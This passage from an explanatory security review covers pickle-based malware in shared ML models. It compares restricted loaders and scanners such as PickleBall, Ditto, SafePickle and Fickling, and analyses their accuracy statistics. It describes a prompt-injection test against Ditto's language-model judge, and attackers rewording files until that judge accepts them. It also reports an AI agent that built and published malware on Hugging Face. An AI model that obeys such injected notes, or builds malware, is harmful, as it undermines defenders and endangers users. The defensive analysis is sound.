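Schneider's results assume that the monitor can stop the program, that the program can't tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor detects every relevant action. The last condition is hard to meet. To ban messages, for example, the monitor's designers have to identify every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

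A restricted loader for pickles can't meet that condition for network connections or file access, because it observes opcodes but not what a library function does after REDUCE has called it. Trying to list every function that can reach the network would mean writing a blocklist. The loader therefore enforces a narrower policy about names, under which a pickle may import and call only what is on an allowlist. It observes everything relevant to this policy. An attacker gains nothing by disguising a name or computing it during loading, because the loader checks the name that the pickle machine finally produces.

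An operating-system sandbox, which limits what a whole program can do, comes closer to the monitor in Schneider's paper. A Python function can normally open a connection only through the operating system, however many other functions it calls along the way. JFrog recommends a sandbox as additional protection. But the sandbox has to allow whatever the loading program needs, and a malicious pickle can use the same permissions.

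### PyTorch's weights-only unpickler

PyTorch calls its restricted loader the weights-only unpickler. It became an option in version 1.13 and later the default. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default applies only if the calling program doesn't supply its own pickle module.

The weights-only unpickler looks each name up in a fixed dictionary of permitted objects and cannot resolve a name that isn't there. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the BUILD instruction works only on tensors, ordered dictionaries and parameters (tensors that training adjusts).

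OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) reports that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run an attacker's commands even with the restricted loader switched on. The flaw was given a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted that PyTorch's documentation described this setting as safe. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the restricted loader the default.

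The change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows that PyTorch's developers added the loader's limitations to their security policy and documentation in October 2025. The SETITEM and storage flaw (NVD, *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026) followed three months later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) credits Zhou with that discovery as well.

### How PickleBall derives its lists

Ideally, PickleBall would derive its policy, the lists of permitted imports and calls, from the program that trained and saved the model, but developers rarely publish that program. PickleBall instead analyses the library's definition of the model's class. The library can only use a saved model that fits this definition, so the definition should show most of what the file needs.

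Kellas and colleagues give an example of a small library in which a Model object has one attribute, its weights, which is a Tensor object. The Tensor class has a special method that tells pickle how to rebuild a tensor, by calling a function that reads weights from a named file. PickleBall keeps a queue of classes to examine, which at first contains only Model:

| Class examined | Has a special rebuilding method? | Added to permitted imports | Added to permitted calls | Added to the queue |
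|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | no | Model | nothing | Tensor |
| Tensor | yes | the function that reads weights | the function that reads weights | no further library classes, because the argument is plain text |

The queue is now empty, so the analysis ends. It always ends, even if two classes refer to each other, because each class enters the queue only once. If Model had subclasses, PickleBall would examine those too, since a saved file might contain one of them.

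A pickle loaded under this policy may import two names and call one of them. In this simplified library, the policy does not restrict which file the permitted function reads.

Real libraries are harder to analyse because a Python variable can hold different types at different times, and a program can add attributes to an object after creating it. Kellas and colleagues therefore describe PickleBall's policies as "unsound and incomplete". The analysis can misjudge what a model needs, so a policy may permit unnecessary functions that an attacker could use, or leave out functions that harmless models need.

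PickleBall is guaranteed to block every unnecessary call only if its analysis had correct type information. Whether or not that information was correct, the loader is designed to prevent a pickle from calling any function that isn't on the list the analysis produced.

To help the analysis, the researchers also had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries in their test, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each. Because the analysis failed to follow much of the code for PyTorch's own classes, they added the list from the weights-only unpickler. PickleBall's policies therefore still depend partly on a list that people wrote by hand.

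### Stubs that fail only when used

The weights-only unpickler stops at the first name in a pickle that isn't permitted. PickleBall instead puts a stub in place of the named object and continues loading. The stub only records the name and raises a security error if any code calls it or otherwise tries to use it.

This makes PickleBall more tolerant of gaps in its lists. Saved models often contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to run the model, such as settings for the training algorithm or the locations of output files. PickleBall's analysis tends to miss these because programs attach them after creating the model. PickleBall created 17 stubs for models from the language-processing library flair, and 17 of the 18 flair models still loaded and worked.

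A stub can't do harm because it contains none of the code from the function it's named after. If a malicious pickle imports a forbidden function and calls it during loading, the call reaches the stub and loading stops. An attacker might instead attach the forbidden function to the model so that it runs when the user first runs the model. In that case the model contains the stub, and the error occurs on that first run. PickleBall can therefore block forbidden imports even after loading has finished, which a loader that only checks opcodes can't do.

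The drawback is that a harmless model may load without error and run for weeks before an unusual input reaches a stub and the model fails. To see how likely this is, Kellas and colleagues ran the models that had loaded with stubs on larger collections of text, speech and images. No stub raised an error, and the results matched those from a normal load. This is reassuring for ordinary use of the four libraries, but no set of test inputs can rule out such a failure.

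### What the test showed

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious ones on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. The harmless models came from 16 libraries, and each had at least 100 downloads a month.

PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models under every library's policy, as did the weights-only unpickler. These models relied on functions that no policy permitted, such as ones that run system commands, so the result shows that both loaders enforce their lists. It is weak evidence about attackers who know the list and use only functions on it, because none of the 84 models was designed to do that.

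The researchers counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded without an error and then produced the same output for a test input as it did after an unrestricted load. PickleBall succeeded on 201 of the 252 models (79.8 percent), and the weights-only unpickler, with its default list, succeeded on 157 (62.3 percent).

Both percentages depend heavily on how many YOLO models the collection contained. Current and older YOLO versions accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. If each of the 16 libraries counts equally, the averages rise to 87.7 percent for PickleBall and 75.0 percent for the weights-only unpickler.

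Two of the failures happened after loading. PickleBall's policy for the speech library MeloTTS covered everything needed to load its models, but two of the models opened a second pickle when they were used. PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module, so it checked the second pickle too and found a call that wasn't permitted. Both models were harmless, so these were false positives. But PickleBall would also have stopped a malicious second pickle that called a forbidden function, while a scanner that examined only the first file would have missed it.

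PickleBall increased loading time by a median of 1.75 percent. Kellas and colleagues compared it with the unpickler written in Python, so someone who normally uses the faster C version might notice a larger difference.

### Which premises a load-time check secures

The proof that an allowlist is sound assumes that the check covers the pickle that runs. A restricted loader meets this assumption for every pickle that reaches it, because the framework has already unpacked the file. Checking during the load also leaves no gap between the check and the load in which an upgrade could happen. An error in the loader normally stops the load, whereas someone can still open the file after a separate scan crashes.

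The premises about the functions themselves are unaffected, and a loader that uses an unsafe list will faithfully permit unsafe calls.

Checking a name during loading also doesn't prove that the code behind it is the code that reviewers read. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that replaces the code behind a permitted name and gets past both scanners and the weights-only unpickler. A loader could detect altered packages by comparing hashes of the installed files with those of the reviewed versions. Ordinary upgrades would also fail this check, and someone would then have to review the new version or generate a new policy for it. Generating a new policy may take little work with PickleBall. When the FlagEmbedding library changed after the evaluation, the old and new policies overlapped by 90 percent, and the same models loaded under both.

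A load-time check also protects only against files that are loaded through it. The weights-only unpickler doesn't cover a framework that uses Python's normal unpickler, or a library like flair that switches the restriction off. It also doesn't cover code that reaches the user outside the pickle. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library used mainly for image generation. The flaws let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard against custom code.

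A load-time check must be installed on the machine that loads the model. A company can do this on its own computers, but a public hosting site can't control how its users load files, so it has to judge the files in advance.

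## What do accuracy tests show, and what can they not show?

A site that judges files in advance can test its scanner on files that people have already labeled harmless or malicious. Accepting even one malicious file proves the scanner unsound, but rejecting all of them doesn't prove it sound, because soundness also covers files outside the test.

These tests report false negatives as a share of the malicious files and false positives as a share of the harmless ones. They also report coverage, the share of files that a scanner finishes scanning.

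### How Ditto judges a pickle

Ditto, which Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines how a file uses a function such as getattr, instead of checking only the function's name.

Ditto lets the machine-learning framework unpack the file, then intercepts the pickle just before the framework would pass it to Python and runs it on an imitation of the pickle machine. Ditto therefore reads the same pickle the framework would load, as long as it chooses the right loading function. It chooses by the file's extension unless the user names another function.

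The imitation machine handles routine opcodes normally, such as those that push a number or make a tuple. It does not carry out imports, calls or alterations that involve anything outside PyTorch's list of permitted functions. Instead, it puts a symbolic value on the stack, a placeholder that records which operation would have produced the object and from what. If a pickle imports getattr and calls it on a layer, Ditto creates one placeholder for getattr and another for the result, so it can continue to the end of the file without calling getattr.

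The resulting record averages 2,995 steps per model, most of which only rebuild weights. Ditto keeps only the suspicious steps and the steps they depend on, which leaves 404 on average. For one malicious model from Hugging Face, Ditto reduced 258 steps to two: the import of a function that runs text as code, and the call that passed it the attacker's text.

A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reads the remaining steps. Under its instructions, any action other than calling functions to load a model's structure and weights is malicious. The language model explains how the file uses each suspicious function and gives a verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious". For one YOLO model, it concluded that getattr only fetched the method that runs the detection layer. In another harmless model, getattr looked up fixed training settings. ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling had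 flagged both models.

### Ditto's results

Qin and colleagues tested the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They took 83 of the malicious files from the collection that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall, and made the other nine themselves. Two of those nine tamper with the extension registry, and the other seven pack the same harmless demonstration attack into different kinds of archive.

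| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Malicious files accepted | Malicious files not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 7 | 9 |
| picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0 | 8 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1 | 9 |
| Ditto | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both rates count only the files that a scanner finished scanning. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows what they leave out. For example, Picklescan's false-negative rate of zero is based on only 84 of the 92 malicious files.

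Failed scans matter most for ModelScan. If a company rejected every file whose scan failed, ModelScan would let through only seven malicious files. But the company would also reject 209 harmless files that ModelScan couldn't scan, on top of the 37 it flagged. Together these are about a quarter of the harmless files, compared with the 4.9 percent in the table.

Ditto did best on every measure except speed. It took 4.2 seconds per file on average, while the others took about a fifth of a second. The harmless files were harder to classify than a random selection would have been, because Hugging Face's own scan had labelled 706 of the 959 "unsafe" or given no valid result for them. All four false-positive rates could therefore be lower on ordinary files.

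Ditto's 0.7 percent is an average over three runs, which produced 20 false alarms. In 13 of them, the language model could not determine whether an unusual step was harmless and defaulted to the cautious answer. In the other seven, its verdict contradicted its reasoning. For example, it described one NVIDIA model as following standard steps and reported nothing malicious, but still labeled it "likely malicious".

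### What happens with a different language model

Qin and colleagues also tested Ditto with two other language models in place of DeepSeek, leaving the rest of Ditto unchanged. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Ditto classified all 1,051 files correctly. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, or 26 percent. Ditto's perfect detection score therefore depends on which language model it uses, and anyone who switches to another has to repeat the test.

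The 24 missed files were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. Accepting them is an error if the policy is that loading may call only the functions needed to rebuild a model, but not if the policy forbids only files that harm the user.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe ModelShield, their tool that runs each model and monitors its requests to the operating system. It flagged only 47 of the 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had labelled malicious. Another 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Most of the remaining missed files failed to run properly on the test machine.

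One of the 84 files contained no attack. Both Qin and colleagues and Ali and Case identified it as a harmless language model mislabeled as malicious, so PickleBall earned part of its perfect score on the collection by blocking a harmless file. An attack mislabeled as harmless would be harder to notice, because the test would count a scanner that accepted it as correct.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that Ditto may give different verdicts on the same file. They also discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker places new instructions for the language model inside a file. In a preliminary test, they hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps and added a note telling the model to ignore warnings. Ditto still detected the attack, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one, designed for a particular language model, might succeed.

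Their remedy is to let users check the verdict against the steps that Ditto kept, which don't depend on the language model. This helps more with false alarms than with missed attacks, since few people will review a file that Ditto has classified as benign.

Ditto also relies on PyTorch's list of permitted functions to decide which steps to pass to the language model. Qin and colleagues write that nobody has found an attack built only from functions on that list. But exploiting the SETITEM and storage flaw that PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0 required no function outside the list. Ditto would probably have discarded the steps of such an attack as routine before they reached the language model.

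### SafePickle's classifier

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues presented in February 2026, uses much less information. It counts how often each opcode appears in a pickle and divides each count by the total number of opcodes. For example, if 30 of a file's 1,000 opcodes are REDUCE, the value for REDUCE is 0.03. The researchers trained several classifiers on these values. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best.

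The values contain no function names or arguments, so SafePickle cannot distinguish between two pickles with the same mix of opcodes, even if one calls a harmless function and the other calls a dangerous one. It can therefore learn which patterns are typical of malicious files, but it cannot establish that a file is safe. Ohayon and colleagues leave its performance on deliberately altered opcode mixes to future work.

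They collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by reading the Python code equivalent to each pickle. On the files held out for testing, the random forest caught 87.5 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the harmless ones. On the collection from Kellas and colleagues, the same classifier caught 93 percent of the malicious files but flagged 39 percent of the harmless ones.

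Changing the collection can hurt other trained detectors even more. Ali and Case tested DynaHug, which learns how harmless models normally behave while loading. It was trained only on text-generation models, and it flagged all 336 files in the same collection, both harmless and malicious.

SafePickle's headline result is an F1 score of 90 percent on its own collection, against 63 percent for the best existing scanner. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number:

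> F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

The published percentages correspond to 14 of 16 malicious files caught and 4 of 130 harmless files flagged. With these counts, the formula gives 28 ÷ (28 + 4 + 2), or 82 percent. The higher figure matches the average of this score and the equivalent score for recognising harmless files, which is 98 percent. The existing scanners' scores cover only the recognition of malicious files, so the comparison is uneven. SafePickle still scores higher than they do on that measure, but by a smaller margin than the headline one.

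Ohayon and colleagues also report that SafePickle was the only tool to detect all nine files they recreated from Liu and colleagues' study. These files hid pickles inside different kinds of archive, so the result shows that SafePickle could find the pickles, but it is only weak evidence that SafePickle can detect attacks that disguise what a pickle does.

### Why Fickling's results disagree

Trail of Bits reported that Fickling caught 100 percent of malicious files and correctly classified 99 percent of clean ones. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5 percent of harmless files. Two other groups got different results again:

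| Test of Fickling | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 100% | 1% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 57% | 14% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, collection from Kellas and colleagues | 88% | 43% |
| Qin and colleagues | 99% of those scanned | 99.5% of those scanned |
| Ali and Case | 2% | 100% |

Fickling's manual on PyPI describes a protection for machine-learning programs that checks each import while a file loads, comparing it with a list of safe imports from machine-learning libraries. The manual also describes a separate, general safety check that can examine a file without loading it and looks for other suspicious signs, such as a result that the pickle computes but never uses.

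Trail of Bits tested the list for machine-learning libraries, which was built from the imports of 3,000 popular model files. Qin and colleagues don't name the mode they ran, but they describe a default list that permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as sets. That description doesn't fit the machine-learning list. They also compared tools that scan files before loading, as the general check does. The two results therefore almost certainly come from different modes and don't contradict each other, although neither group reports running both modes on the same files.

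The general check also requires the tester to choose which verdicts count as alarms. According to the manual for DefectDojo, a program that collects security reports, Fickling gives each file one of five verdicts, from "likely safe" to "overtly malicious". A tester who counts everything except "likely safe" as an alarm will report more false positives than one who counts only the most serious verdicts.

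OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) also describes the bug that made the general check skip its list of safe imports. That bug doesn't explain the false alarms, because skipping a check makes a scanner more lenient.

The malicious files in the last two rows of the table are largely the same, yet Fickling caught 82 in one test and 2 in the other. Ali and Case attribute their low figure to crashes and to PyTorch archives that Fickling couldn't read. ModelScan's results also vary between research groups. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file in the collection from Kellas and colleagues, while Ali and Case found that it flagged 16 of 252. An accuracy figure means little without the scanner's version, its settings and the rule for counting failed scans.

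Trail of Bits made the malicious files in its test by inserting attacks into clean ones. If those attacks used functions outside Fickling's allowlist, catching them all shows only that Fickling enforces the list, as in PickleBall's test. Trail of Bits also took the clean test files from public Hugging Face repositories, the same source it had used to build the list. If the two sets overlapped, the 99 percent result on clean files would overstate Fickling's accuracy on new ones.

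### What zero misses in 92 files proves

Suppose that Ditto misses a fraction p of all malicious files and that the 92 in the test are a random sample of them. The chance that it catches every file in the sample is (1 − p)⁹²:

| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 92 files |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40% |
| 3.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.9% |

A scanner that misses one malicious file in 100 would still get a perfect score in 40 percent of such tests. By convention, researchers rule out miss rates that would produce a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. The test therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3.2 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer.

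Repeating the test three times doesn't make the sample larger, because each run used the same 92 files. Near-copies also add little information. Seven of the files contain the same attack in different packaging, and many others do little more than print a message. If the 92 files amounted to only 30 independent examples, the upper limit would be about 9.5 percent.

Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would require the scanner to catch about 3,000 malicious files without a miss. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, so at that rate researchers would have to search nearly 8 million models to find that many. Even then, the test would only estimate how often the scanner fails, whereas the proof for an allowlist covers every file that meets its conditions.

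### Attackers choose which files to send

The calculation also assumes that future malicious files resemble the ones in the test. Attacks change even when nobody is trying to defeat a particular test, and Ali and Case's results show how much these changes can matter. They ran four static scanners, including Promptfoo's ModelAudit, on the older collection and on the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

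| Scanner | Caught in the older collection (84 files) | Caught among the 2026 finds (41 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 29% |
| picklescan | 94% | 56% |
| Fickling | 2% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 93% |

ModelScan went from missing about one attack in nine to missing more than two in three. The second column probably isn't a fair sample of attacks in 2026 either, because it includes only models that ModelShield detected and leaves out any that only the other scanners would have caught.

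An attacker can also test files against a scanner before publishing any. If the scanner misses 3.2 percent of the attacker's variations at random, an attacker who tries 100 has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. The attacker then publishes only that one, so the scanner misses 100 percent of what is published.

Liu and colleagues likewise chose gadgets that were missing from the scanners' blocklists, and most of them got past even the best scanner. Ali and Case later tested 15 functions from that study, including some well-known ones, and found that picklescan caught 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15. High scores on published attacks are good evidence that a scanner will stop people who reuse those attacks, but not that it will stop someone who looks for a new one.

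Ditto is harder to defeat by substituting one function for another, because it sends any function outside PyTorch's list to the language model. But Qin and colleagues have released Ditto, so an attacker can run it and keep rewording a file until the language model accepts it. To measure resistance to this, testers would have to give skilled attackers a copy of the scanner and time to work against it. The prompt-injection test was a small step toward such a test.

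### False alarms when malicious files are rare

In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, about one file in 11 is malicious, but the proportion on a public site is far smaller. Ali and Case's count works out to about one model in 2,600. An earlier study that they cite found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. Both figures include only detected attacks.

Suppose a site scans a million files, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, and that Ditto performs as it did in the benchmark:

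| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | about 7,000 | about 992,900 | 999,900 |

On the site, Ditto would raise about 7,100 alarms, and one in 71 would be real. In the benchmark, 92 of about 99 alarms were real. Ditto's error rates are the same in both cases, and the share of real alarms differs because the site has far more harmless files for each malicious one. At ten minutes per alarm, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than six months to check them all.

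At the false-positive rates from the same benchmark, ModelScan would raise about 49,000 false alarms and picklescan about 287,000. F1 scores don't carry over to the site either. Ditto's F1 score was 0.966 on the benchmark but would be about 0.03 on the site, even if it treated each file the same way.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent. Showing that a scanner had reached that rate would take about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm. ModelShield raised none on 252 harmless files, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.2 percent, or about 12,000 false alarms per million harmless files.

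*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) compared four static tools and found that some flagged too many harmless models while others missed attacks in certain file formats. Nice concluded that relying on a single tool to pass or fail files is brittle. Raising an alarm only when two scanners both flag a file could reduce false alarms. If each scanner had a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent and they made their mistakes independently, both would flag only about 49 of the million harmless files.

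Scanners tend to make mistakes on the same files, as ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling did with the 21 harmless models that use getattr or similar functions. If a site runs two scanners and rejects only the files that both flag, it accepts every attack that either one misses, but if it rejects any file that either one flags, it gets the false alarms of both.

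## Is imperfect scanning good enough in practice?

Imperfect scanning is good enough for choosing which files a person should examine first and for blocking known attacks, but not for certifying that an unfamiliar file is safe. Defenders of scanning tend to point to the attacks it stops, while critics point to users who treat a clean scan as proof that a file is safe.

### The case for scanning

Companies that run scanners rarely claim that the scanners are sound. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, written when safetensors was still an experiment, warns that the company's scan of pickle imports "is not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face scanned pickles because so many people used them and moving everyone to a new format would take time. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickles, do nothing, or look for a middle ground. A scanner that catches some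 attacks is better than nothing, as long as it doesn't make people careless.

Scanning can also cover far more files than human reviewers ever could. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by 1 April 2025, about six months after it began working with Hugging Face. In the previous 30 days it had answered 226 million requests from the site, in about 8 milliseconds each. Most of these must have been requests for stored results, since there were 50 times as many requests as model versions. A site can therefore scan a file once and show the result to everyone who considers downloading it.

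Most of the malicious models found so far are crude. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, JFrog flagged about 100 worrying models on Hugging Face in 2024. About a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the machine. JFrog thought other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models. Of the 84 supposedly malicious files that Kellas and colleagues collected, at least 16 only printed text.

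Against attackers like these, even a mediocre scanner makes a difference. Suppose a company loads 1,000 models a year, picked at random from a site where one in 2,600 is malicious, as in Ali and Case's count. The catch rates below are the ones they measured on the malicious models they found in 2026:

| Scanner | Attacks caught | Malicious models loaded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | one every 2.6 years |
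| picklescan | 56% | one every 6 years |
| ModelAudit | 93% | one every 37 years |

Real companies mostly load popular models, which are probably safer than a random selection, so all three intervals may be too short. The comparison between them holds only if attackers don't adapt to the scanner.

Scanning can also make an attack harder to carry out. In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that tried to open a reverse shell and that the site's scan had not flagged as unsafe. The attackers had used an unusual type of archive, which was probably why picklescan missed the attack. But PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open that archive either, so the attack would have failed against most potential victims. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours.

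The same two files exposed a second weakness that would have taken an attacker much less effort to exploit. Their pickles were broken partway through. Python runs each opcode as it reads it, so it would have run the attack before reaching the broken part. Picklescan stopped with an error and didn't report the dangerous function. Hugging Face then changed picklescan to handle such files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method, but its researcher Zanki called the method a "legitimate" threat to developers in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

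JFrog describes scanning as the "first layer of security" and argues that a well-maintained blocklist is the right balance between safety and speed. In its view, overly strict allowlists delay releases and encourage developers to bypass or disable security controls. JFrog sells a scanner, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the worry is realistic, and it matters because a sound check that people disable protects them less than an unsound one they leave on. The developers of flair, for example, switched off PyTorch's restricted loader because its allowlist didn't cover their models.

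Layers are useful because one can catch what another misses. If a scanner misses 10 percent of attacks and a sandbox fails to contain 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both, provided the two fail independently. Independence is plausible for a scanner and a sandbox, since one checks a file's contents and the other limits what a running program can do. It is less plausible for two scanners with similar blocklists.

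One scanner can still catch what another misses. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested this by uploading attacks to Hugging Face with the company's permission. Picklescan classified one malicious pickle as "not a pickle" because of its file extension, but Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both recognised it. Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so it still labelled the file "Unsafe".

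### The case against relying on a clean result

The evidence that most attacks are crude comes from the attacks that people have found. JFrog found its 100 models by searching for known exploits, which would have missed unfamiliar attacks however common they were. Ali and Case found attacks by watching what models did when they ran, and ModelScan missed 71 percent of those attacks. Crude attacks may be the most common kind, but counting the attacks that scanners recognise can't establish that.

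Attackers can also test a file against a scanner before they use it. In *Free Hugs*, researchers at the security company Checkmarx describe uploading malicious models to Hugging Face, which flagged them. The researchers then read picklescan's source code, found a function missing from its blocklist, and made a version that picklescan no longer treated as dangerous. The maintainer promptly blocked the function, but the researchers found others. They concluded that scanners for malicious models "simply cannot be trusted".

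Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are free to download, so an attacker can test a file against them as often as they like without uploading it. Protect AI and JFrog run their scanners as services, which gives them a chance to notice someone submitting one variation after another. But Hugging Face shows the services' results on public pages, so an attacker with several accounts can still learn which files pass.

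The argument that scanning makes attackers work harder is weaker when they can reuse that work. An attacker who finds a way past a scanner can use it in any number of files until somebody notices. Software can also do much of the work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a second malicious repository five hours after its first. Hugging Face showed no warning for the second, although the attack was in ordinary Python files rather than a pickle.

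Many users depend on the same scanner, so one bypass may work against many of them. JFrog calls the widespread reliance on picklescan a "single point of failure". Running a second scanner doesn't always help. Checkmarx found that ModelScan, whose developers copied picklescan's fixes, shared a gap with picklescan.

A scanning service can also label a file safe when none of its scanners could check it. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two attacks in a format that none of Hugging Face's scanners supported. One scanner returned "not a pickle", another "not a model", and the other two "No issue". None of these counted as a warning, so Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

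Such labels affect how people feel about loading models. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said that getting a model from a site with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable. The survey was small and measured comfort, not behaviour. But if labels do change behaviour, they can cancel the benefit of scanning. For example, a scanner that catches 90 percent of attacks doesn't make users safer if its label leads them to load ten times as many files from strangers.

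### What the labels on popular files meant

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on files from popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found valid results for 8,859 files:

| Hugging Face's label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. The most popular one came from an organisation's repository with about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label evidently didn't deter people. They don't report a similar inspection of the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so the counts don't show how many attacks the scan missed. Another 685 pickle-based files had no valid result, including one from an IBM repository with 2.6 million monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues inspected those too and found no attacks.

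A warning on a third of popular files isn't much use to someone deciding whether to load one of them. At ten minutes each, checking the 2,998 files would take about 500 hours. JFrog (2025) counted more than 28,000 models labeled "suspicious" on the whole site, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that users had learned to ignore the label. The same article describes a model that had only that label, even though its hidden code could run system commands.

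The labels are hard to interpret partly because the scanners apply different policies. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code's purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner extracts the code and tries to determine whether it is harmful. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* justifies the second approach by noting that code in a model file "is not always malicious". Either policy is reasonable by itself, but Hugging Face shows the more severe verdict, so a warning may mean that a scanner found an attack or only that the file can run code. JFrog's manual, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, cautions that some models Hugging Face marks as dangerous are harmless and that some malicious models are not marked.

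Hugging Face's documentation leaves it to users to decide whether a file is safe. To do that, they have to know what the file does with a function such as getattr, but Qin and colleagues point out that picklescan and ModelScan report only that the file imports it. The hard part of the judgement therefore falls to users who may never have heard of getattr, instead of to security specialists.

### Ranking files for review

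An unsound scanner can still help reviewers decide which files to check first, as long as attacks are more common among the files it flags than among the rest.

By this standard, even a scanner with a very high rate of false alarms can be valuable. JFrog analysed all the models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe because of pickle scanning, and found that more than 96 percent were harmless. A user who took the label as proof of an attack would nearly always be wrong. But up to one in 25 flagged models was a real attack, compared with between one in 2,600 and one in 7,700 on the site as a whole. If the true share was close to one in 25, a reviewer who started with the flagged models would find attacks 100 to 300 times as fast as one who picked models at random. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies and dates.

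The 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues inspected are consistent with this. If one flagged file in 25 were malicious, a random sample of 21 would contain no malicious files about 42 percent of the time. Popular repositories are also unlikely to contain malicious models, since such a model usually has to go unnoticed for some time before it reaches 1,000 downloads a month.

When a scanner used to rank files for review misses an attack, the file stays in the large group that nobody was going to review. Users are no worse off than without the scanner, unless someone treats that group as cleared. To prevent that, a site could leave unflagged files unlabeled or use a label such as "no known attack found".

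Scanners can also speed up each review. Hugging Face lists the imports next to each pickle and highlights suspicious ones, so a reviewer who knows the libraries can often begin with a few import names instead of the whole file.

### Blocking known malware

Once somebody has confirmed an attack, a scanner can look for copies of it. The simplest method is to compare each file's cryptographic hash with those of known malicious files. ReversingLabs published the hashes of four files from the two repositories it reported, so any company could check whether it had downloaded one of them. This method raises practically no false alarms, but changing a single byte of the file defeats it. A blocklist entry for the function that the attack used will also catch altered copies, but it will flag harmless files that need the same function.

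JFrog maintains a continuously updated database of known malicious models, which a company can use to block downloads as well as to scan files it already has. JFrog gives the example of a model that Hugging Face had labelled safe, although loading it would fetch a second, malicious model. A filter on the company's network could block the second model even if the first passed every scan. JFrog sells such a filter, and its example describes how the filter would respond, not an attack it stopped.

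A scanner used to block known attacks doesn't need to be sound, because it only has to establish that a file doesn't match anything on a list. Its effectiveness depends on how soon a new attack is added to the list and how soon everyone who relies on the list receives the update. For this use, picklescan's long series of corrections is ordinary maintenance, and it counts against the tool only when people use it to certify files as safe.

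### Certifying unknown files

Many companies keep an internal registry of approved models that employees can load without further checks. If a company uses a scanner to decide what enters the registry, each attack the scanner misses can reach everyone in the company. The scanner therefore needs to be sound, at least for the company's own policy and the software on its machines.

Nice tested whether static analysis could serve as such a "certification gate", in a study that the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, published in March 2026. He built a collection of clean and poisoned models, saved in three common ways, and inserted the attacks using several groups of high-risk opcodes. He then compared Fickling, ModelScan, picklescan and Python's pickletools, which lists a pickle's opcodes.

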